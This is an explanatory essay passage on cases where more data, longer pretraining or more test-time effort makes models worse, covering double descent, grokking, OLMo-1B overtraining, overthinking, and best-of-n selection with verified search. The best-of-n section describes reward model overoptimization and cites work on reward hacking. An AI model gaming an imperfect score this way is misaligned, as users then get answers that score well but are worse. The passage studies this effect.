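More data can hurt because it can bring a model of fixed size closer to the peak in error. Nakkiran examined the simplest case in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). Suppose a learner has to estimate 100 coefficients, whose squares add up to 1, from random inputs and outputs with a noise variance of 0.1. It picks the best fit and, where several fit equally well, the one with the smallest coefficients. The standard formulas give an expected squared error of 0.60 after 50 examples, 1.1 after 90 and 9.8 after 98. The error then falls to 1.1 after 110 examples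 and 0.10 after 200. With no examples, the learner would set every coefficient to zero and have an error of 1, about a tenth of its error after 98.

The harm comes from a learner that trusts noisy examples too much, and a well-chosen pull toward zero removes the peak here as well.

Longer training can also bring a late improvement. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on examples generated by a rule, such as part of a table of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. On some tasks, a network fitted its training examples but did no better than chance on the rest of the table. After much more training, its accuracy on the rest rose to 100%, a change the researchers call "grokking". It resembles a child memorizing a list of products and much later understanding how multiplication works.

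In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the network's parameters. A network with large parameters can fit its training examples without having found the rule. Networks handle new examples well only when their parameters are within a narrower range of sizes, and weight decay can slowly shrink large parameters into that range. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks.

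Prolonged training doesn't always lead to generalization, though. In one experiment from *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model reached about 98% on the kinds of addition and subtraction it was trained on but stayed at 0% on a kind it was not, even after prolonged training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that as the arithmetic table gets larger, fewer model sizes show the delayed improvement consistently. Most large language models go through their text only about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so grokking in its original form, after long repetition of the same examples, can hardly occur in them.

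### Whether overfitting marks a limit to learning

Double descent and grokking considerably weaken the argument that overfitting, in which a model gets worse if it trains past a certain point, is direct evidence for the sufficient view. In double descent, error rises as a model is enlarged and then falls again, so someone who stopped at the first rise could miss a much better model. In grokking, a network finds the rule behind its examples after it has memorized them, and ending training at memorization could prevent this. In Min's experiments, the point at which further passes stopped helping the smallest model moved from 40 to 240 passes with no change in the text, so the limit came from the training method.

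A second pass over the same text was worth nearly as much as new text, so the networks must have failed to learn a great deal from the first. An ideal learner with enough memory would take everything relevant from a text in one reading and gain nothing from another. Overfitting through repetition can't explain why some models do worse after longer pretraining on new text.

But these results don't support endless learning from a fixed text either. In the extrapolations of Kim and colleagues, larger models and larger groups of models bring the loss closer to a fixed value but never below it. That value was lower with more text for every method they tested. A finite text holds finite information about everything else people write, so a learner that had extracted all of it would need new evidence to improve.

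Developers will usually have to end training well before additional passes stop helping. Min estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would keep improving noticeably for about 214 passes, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. That many passes would take more than 22 years on 6,144 processors.

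## OLMo-1B: longer pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Overtraining is harder to notice than overfitting, which raises the loss on held-out text during pretraining. With overtraining, the pretraining loss keeps falling and the damage appears only after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues reported this effect in March 2025 in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and called it "catastrophic overtraining". It mainly concerns small models, which developers train for much longer than scaling laws recommend because they are cheaper to run afterward. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 1,900.

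### The experiment

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers released the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints, the last two saved after about 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. In the main test they used Anthropic-HH, a collection of 180,000 instructions with responses. They tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and for each checkpoint kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, where a larger model judges how often the responses beat those of a reference model. They also gave the fine-tuned models general tests, including science questions (ARC), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and sentence completion (HellaSwag).

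Before fine-tuning, scores rose with every extension of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and it also did worse on PIQA and HellaSwag. Overall, it performed at the level of the fine-tuned 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had half as much pretraining.

OLMo-1B also got worse when the team tuned it on 200,000 examples from TULU, another instruction collection. When they tuned it to answer questions about images, its image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, but it lost more of its general ability. On PIQA, that loss outweighed everything the extra pretraining had added.

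Springer and colleagues found no such drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on at most 1.3 trillion tokens. In their introduction, they describe overtraining as consistent across a range of models, but OLMo-1B is the only full-sized model in their summary of the declines.

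The 7-billion-parameter result is weak evidence that larger models avoid this decline. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the larger model was trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on that ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

Other researchers have found similar but sometimes milder effects. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that, for models tuned on Anthropic-HH, longer pretraining kept lowering the loss on that data, while the loss on a different set of conversations leveled off or rose slightly. Late pretraining checkpoints made about equally good chat models.

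### Why the same fine-tuning does more damage

A network stores all its skills in one shared set of parameters, so fine-tuning for one task also disturbs the others. How much a model loses depends on how far its parameters move and how sensitive its performance is to those changes. Springer and colleagues propose that this sensitivity grows throughout pretraining. At first, the gains from longer pretraining exceed the added loss from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model still improves. Eventually the added loss becomes larger than the gains, and longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

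To test this, they trained models with 15 million, 30 million and 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added a small random number to every parameter. Random noise contains nothing for a model to learn, so any harm must come from disturbing the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to the predictions of models that had been pretrained longer. With enough noise, error on web text therefore fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. When more noise was added, error began to rise after less pretraining.

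Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. It changed the parameters by about the same amount however long pretraining had lasted, so the growing damage came from greater sensitivity to those changes, not from larger ones. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but could also leave a model worse at its new task. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually made the 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, including mathematics and code. On two of the six, it made the model worse at the new task itself.

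They also proved that overtraining can occur in a very simple network that only multiplies and adds. During pretraining, this network learns features in order from strongest to weakest. Each unlearned feature adds the square of its strength to the loss. Fine-tuning then moves every learned feature to the strength the new task requires, but leaves unlearned features at zero. Suppose the pretraining task has features of strength 6, 3 and 1, and the new task requires strengths of 7, 4 and 3.

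| Features learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Loss on the new task after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Learning the third feature lowers the pretraining loss from 1 to 0. But fine-tuning then moves that feature from 1 to 3, which adds 4 to the loss. Never learning it would have added only 1. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained values delays this kind of harm but worsens results on the new task.

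In this example, the loss on the new task falls to zero. The theory therefore explains how longer pretraining can make a model lose older skills, but not why OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, which the team was training it to do.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

Researchers describe a model's sensitivity by its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from a minimum. The table compares two loss curves for a model with a single parameter, where x is the distance from the minimum. The sharp curve has the lower minimum, just as a model has lower loss after longer pretraining.

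| Distance moved (x) | Loss on the flat curve, 2.20 + x²/2 | Loss on the sharp curve, 2.10 + 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| 0.3 | 2.245 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.325 | 2.60 |

If nobody changes the parameter, the sharp model is better. Moving it by 0.5 adds 0.125 to the loss on the flat curve and four times as much on the sharp one, so the model that started out better ends up clearly worse. For small movements in a real network, the increase is roughly

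increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

where the curvature is 1 for the flat curve and 4 for the sharp one.

The learning rate affects which of these minima training can reach. In the simplest method, each step moves the parameter downhill by the learning rate times the slope. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the parameter is 0.1 from the minimum. On the flat curve, the slope there is 0.1, so one step lands on the minimum. On the sharp curve, the slope is 0.4, so the first step overshoots to −0.3 and the next to 0.9. Training can settle into the sharp minimum only if the learning rate is below 0.5, or in general below 2 divided by the curvature.

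Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pretraining, because smaller steps bring the loss down further. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this lets the model move into a sharper region and so causes overtraining. All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had both more training and a lower learning rate than the earlier ones. Springer and colleagues had pointed out this problem themselves.

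Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding slight noise to a model's parameters and measuring how much its predictions changed. Of their five models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion) were the most informative, because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose dramatically once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the amount of general ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. SmolLM3 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, more per parameter than OLMo-1B, so if the number of tokens were the main cause, the damage should have grown long before the learning rate fell.

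The evidence is correlational, and the team's one attempt at a direct test failed. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect the runs were too short or a change in the training text interfered.

Sharpness also imperfectly predicts how much a large change will hurt. Springer and colleagues found that large changes did far more damage than the curvature at the minimum predicted. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that predictions of this kind usually overstated the damage from fine-tuning.

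### More tokens or a lower learning rate?

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the controlled comparison that Rofin and colleagues lacked. They pretrained models from scratch on the same text, using some schedules that lowered the learning rate and one that kept it constant. The table compares the constant rate, on each measure, with the best of the schedules that lowered it.

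| Model | Pretraining loss | Average test score before fine-tuning | Average test score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 1.7 lower | 0.3 higher |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 1.5 lower | 0.7 higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 0.8 lower | 1.1 higher |

Each time, the constant learning rate gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one after it. Lowering the rate left the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp. The gains after fine-tuning are small, but about the size of the OLMo-1B effect. This is good evidence that the schedule matters. It doesn't show that the number of tokens is irrelevant, since the models in each comparison had trained on the same amount of text.

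The number of pretraining tokens may matter too. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their small models, and the models with longer pretraining were still more fragile. But their schedule lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the two causes more cleanly, although they studied a different disturbance. They rounded each parameter to a few bits, which developers do to save memory. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, and at several points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens they finished a copy by lowering the rate. Rounding did about equal damage to every finished copy. But in a 70-million-parameter model, the damage still grew slowly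 with the number of tokens. The learning rate therefore seems to be the larger cause, at least for rounding, but perhaps not the only one in very small models.

### Did the model know too much?

The OLMo-1B result might seem to show that a model can know too much. The best evidence against this comes from fine-tuning the same checkpoints differently. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, first reproduced the decline with ordinary fine-tuning. They then started fine-tuning on the pretraining objective and shifted gradually to the instructions:

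training loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × instruction loss

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. With this change, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the best result on TULU came from the final checkpoint. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also helped. If the last 700 billion tokens had given the model harmful knowledge, a gentler transition should not have turned the most heavily trained checkpoint into the best one.

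Watts and colleagues, who include three members of the Springer team, reached a similar conclusion by changing the pretraining. At each step, their method looks for a nearby setting of the parameters where the loss is higher and uses the slope there to update the model. This steers the model toward flatter minima but roughly doubles the computing per step. After fine-tuning on computer code, the loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 for a 60-million-parameter model trained this way, compared with 0.5 for a model trained in the usual way. The flatter models also deteriorated less than other models that had predicted text equally well before fine-tuning, so how well a model has learned to predict doesn't determine how fragile it is.

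The method also worked at a larger scale, as a short final training stage for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The model scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2), but lost 31% less general ability when tuned on mathematics and 35% less when tuned on instructions. It showed no benefit when tuned on music.

Brittleness explains these results much better than excess knowledge does. The simple network is consistent with a limited version of the excess-knowledge view, because fine-tuning can distort features that a model has learned. But this is a reason to protect those features during later training, and the base OLMo-1B model was still improving at 3 trillion tokens. The case gives the sufficient view little support. It also exposes a practical problem for the unlimited view, since a system that must keep learning needs parameters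 that can change without destroying what it learned earlier.

Even a brittle model can be the best choice for some uses. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models that make several attempts at each problem and succeed if any attempt is right. If the computing used for answers is fixed, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, while a model four times its size that is right 50% of the time gets only one attempt. In tests of models with up to 901 million parameters, training small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter worked best. This remained true after fine-tuning, even though these models were harder to fine-tune.

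### Larger models

The factors behind overtraining have appeared in models well above a billion parameters, such as SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter model of Yano and colleagues. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding did much more damage to OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, after a steep final drop in the learning rate.

None of these studies shows that longer pretraining left a larger model worse overall after fine-tuning, as it did OLMo-1B. A model can lose more in fine-tuning and still perform better afterward if it gained enough in pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo result doesn't rule out such a decline either. A direct test would pretrain several large models for very different amounts of time, end each run with the same drop in learning rate, and fine-tune them all in the same way.

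## Refining an answer too far

Extra effort can also backfire after training, when a model's parameters no longer change. The model can put more work into an answer by reasoning for longer before replying, or by writing many answers and submitting the one that scores best. Both methods usually help at first, but either can make the answer worse if taken too far.

### Tasks that make longer reasoning fail

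Longer reasoning has driven much of the recent progress in AI. Kimi K3, for example, solved over three times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at maximum effort as at low effort. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. They compared long and short reasoning in nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one setup, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let the model choose and ranked five answers to each question by length.

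The simplest task was counting. The models had to say how many fruits there were in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were statistics, and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek R1 did much worse when it chose how long to reason. With five distracting statements, it was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved on the code version when told to reason more.

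Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its estimates got worse. It gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this, however long it reasoned.

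The third task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out each person's job, pet and so on. When models chose their own length, their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest. When the prompt set the length, the results were mixed, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again. A model that has lost track of the clues tends to keep writing when it chooses its own length, so its long answers would contain more mistakes even if length did no harm. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because there the researchers controlled how much reasoning they asked for.

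Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic problems as reasoning got longer. They built their own tasks to provoke failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### Distraction and false recognition

The models' written reasoning suggests that in the counting task they tended to go wrong by trying to use everything in the prompt. They would consider the simple answer, go back to the irrelevant details and end up with a wrong number.

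Models also treated easy questions as famous hard ones. In one prompt, a room of n people had a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models recognized the birthday paradox and started solving it. o3 did better when the prompt contained more distracting statements, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. Stored knowledge did harm here, since a model that had never encountered the paradox could not have made this mistake. But the knowledge was correct, and the models erred by applying it without reading the question carefully.

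Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found similar distraction on a wider range of tasks. They added irrelevant documents, unrelated conversations or passages written to mislead to 11 existing tests. The misleading passages lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0. With distractions present, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, and models attended disproportionately to the distracting text, especially when they got the answer wrong.

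An agent that met the assumptions of Good's theorem would ignore an irrelevant document. These models could not reliably do so, though training helped. Lee and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for right answers, which raised its average score on the tests with misleading passages from 24.6 to 31.5. Also rewarding it for picking out the helpful information raised the score to 33.4.

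### Right answers that turn wrong

A model can also abandon a correct answer as it keeps reasoning, even when nothing in the question is misleading. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) stopped two 32-billion-parameter models at regular points in their reasoning and recorded their answers. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table shows the results for one of them, a version of DeepSeek R1, on 60 problems from a mathematics competition.

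| Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy | Change per extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | +6.4 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | +4.4 points |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | +1.8 points |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | +0.5 points |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They report that, on a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, harmful changes began to outnumber helpful ones at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for the hardest. They read 80 of the harmful changes on the competition problems. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, then decided it had counted some cases twice and settled on 198. In another 16, it tried a second method and made a mistake. In the other 10, its writing became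 repetitive and unfocused.

The study's counts are hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onward, it reports 61 changes from right to wrong on the competition problems and 43 from wrong to right. That should leave 18 fewer right answers out of 60, yet accuracy rose by about one point over the same range. The drop after 12,000 tokens is also only about half a problem. The study is good evidence that the benefit of reasoning shrinks, but weak evidence about where harm begins. Its finding that easy problems need less reasoning is more convincing, because accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest.

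Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy consistently rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines.

### Knowing when to stop

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence, in *Thinking Past the Answer*, that models often have the answer well before they stop reasoning. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer at once. This let them separate harmless wordiness, where the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, where it then switches to a wrong one.

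Alibaba's Qwen3 solved 25.0% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition without reasoning and 58.3% with its usual reasoning. Stopping it the first time it reached the right answer would have raised its score to 91.7%. It therefore reached the right answer to a third of the problems without giving it as its final answer.

Nobody could achieve that last score in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires already knowing the answer. The method also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a test with four choices per question, a program that made five random guesses would be right at least once 76% of the time. Luck can't explain much of the competition result, though, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found that, on questions about images, harmful overthinking was more common with open answers than with multiple choice, whereas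 lucky guessing would produce the opposite pattern.

They then tried a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. On the image questions, models stopped once their answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average reasoning from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps lowered it to 63.2%. A stable answer is evidently not a reliable sign that the model has understood enough. Zhou and colleagues instead looked for signs of trouble, such as frequent hesitation or changes of answer. Their rule kept 97% of the best accuracy with 60% of the computing, so it saved computing but did not improve the answers.

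Caldarella and colleagues used another model to sort 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking on the image questions by cause. Most involved faulty logic or misreading the picture, and arithmetic slips were not the main cause for any model on any test. In one case, the question was which animal would become less common if gulls disappeared. The model correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, although it had just explained that herring would increase.

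These results give some support to the view that intelligence needs only sufficient understanding, because further reasoning often added nothing to an answer that was already right. But reasoning still more than doubled Qwen3's score, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ARC-AGI-3 with settings that kept its earlier reasoning, so length alone isn't the problem. Most of the models in these overthinking studies date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at stopping at the right point.

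### Choosing the best of many answers

A model can write n answers to the same question and submit the best one, a method called best-of-n. Having people judge every answer would take too long, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. It learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Its scores only approximate what people want, so the more answers it scores, the more likely it is that a bad one will get a high score.

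Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push this method. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then picked answers with a small reward model and checked their true quality, as the large one judged it. As n increased, true quality rose and then fell. It followed the formula

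gain in true quality = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how much the selected answers differ, as a group, from the model's ordinary answers. Its square is a standard measure called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gain is greatest at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and falls back to zero at d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, with quality measured in standard deviations of the model's ordinary answers, the gain peaks at d = 2.

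| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from 4. Choosing from about 24 million would give an answer no better on average than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true quality fell more slowly. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train the model on the scores, quality also rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula, d(a − b log d).

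### Why true quality falls

Random errors in the scores alone can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average will be, on average, only 2 points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

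Gao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training examples, the model may have learned that longer is always better. A search through thousands of answers is then likely to find a very long, rambling one with a top score. The cubic curve that overfitted four readings failed similarly, outside the range of those readings.

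*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality when developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's preferences. It also reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits this kind of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

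Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the largest d² allowed, M is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3, so this ceiling stops rising once K reaches 5.3, or about 550 answers in best-of-n. The gain can't exceed 3.3. A million comparisons would raise the ceiling to 4.5, so a hundred times as much data adds only about 37%.

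Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best gain they could reach closely tracked the square root of log M, though for the smallest scorer log M fitted almost as well. More evidence kept helping, but by less and less, and extra searching was useful only as far as the evidence supported it.

In their theory, the gain levels off rather than falling because they assume an ideal scorer that rates each answer at its expected quality given the data. This scorer would give an unfamiliar answer only an average score, so a longer search would not favor it. The fall in true quality is therefore a sign that the scorer is overconfident about unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes choosing among answers more pessimistically, without changing the reward model.

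### Search with a correct test

Much longer searches do no harm when a reliable test decides what to keep. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems, has questioned how OpenAI found the proof so fast (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*), but that dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

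The agents must have followed many wrong ideas, but those could not spoil the final result. A search that keeps only what passes a correct test discards every wrong attempt, so later attempts cannot replace a valid proof with an invalid one. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof. The chance of having one after n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. By contrast, the model that replaced 220 with 198 had no way to test which answer was right, and in best-of-n a worse answer can replace a better one merely by getting a higher score.

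The same reasoning applies to gradual improvement if a program replaces its best result only when a correct test shows the new one is better. Unreliable judgment can still guide the search. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to pick the most useful ideas from each group of agents and share them with the other groups. Poor choices would have wasted time, but they could not have made an invalid proof pass the check.

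The test has to be extremely reliable when right answers are rare. Suppose that one attempt in a million yields a valid proof, and that the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000. It will then accept about 100 invalid proofs for every valid one, so the first proof it accepts has only about a 1% chance of being valid. Searching for longer then mostly raises the chance of ending with an invalid proof.

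Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it is given. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to make sure the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. A search for anything that passes will also tend to find whatever is easiest to prove. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett writes that the Navier-Stokes proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". Even if the proof is correct, it may not answer the question some people wanted answered.

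Searching costs money even with a correct test. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, and the company would have spent that money even if the agents had found nothing. Many tasks, such as writing an essay or advising a patient, have no such test. A system then has to rely on its own judgment or an imperfect score, and more effort can make its answer worse.
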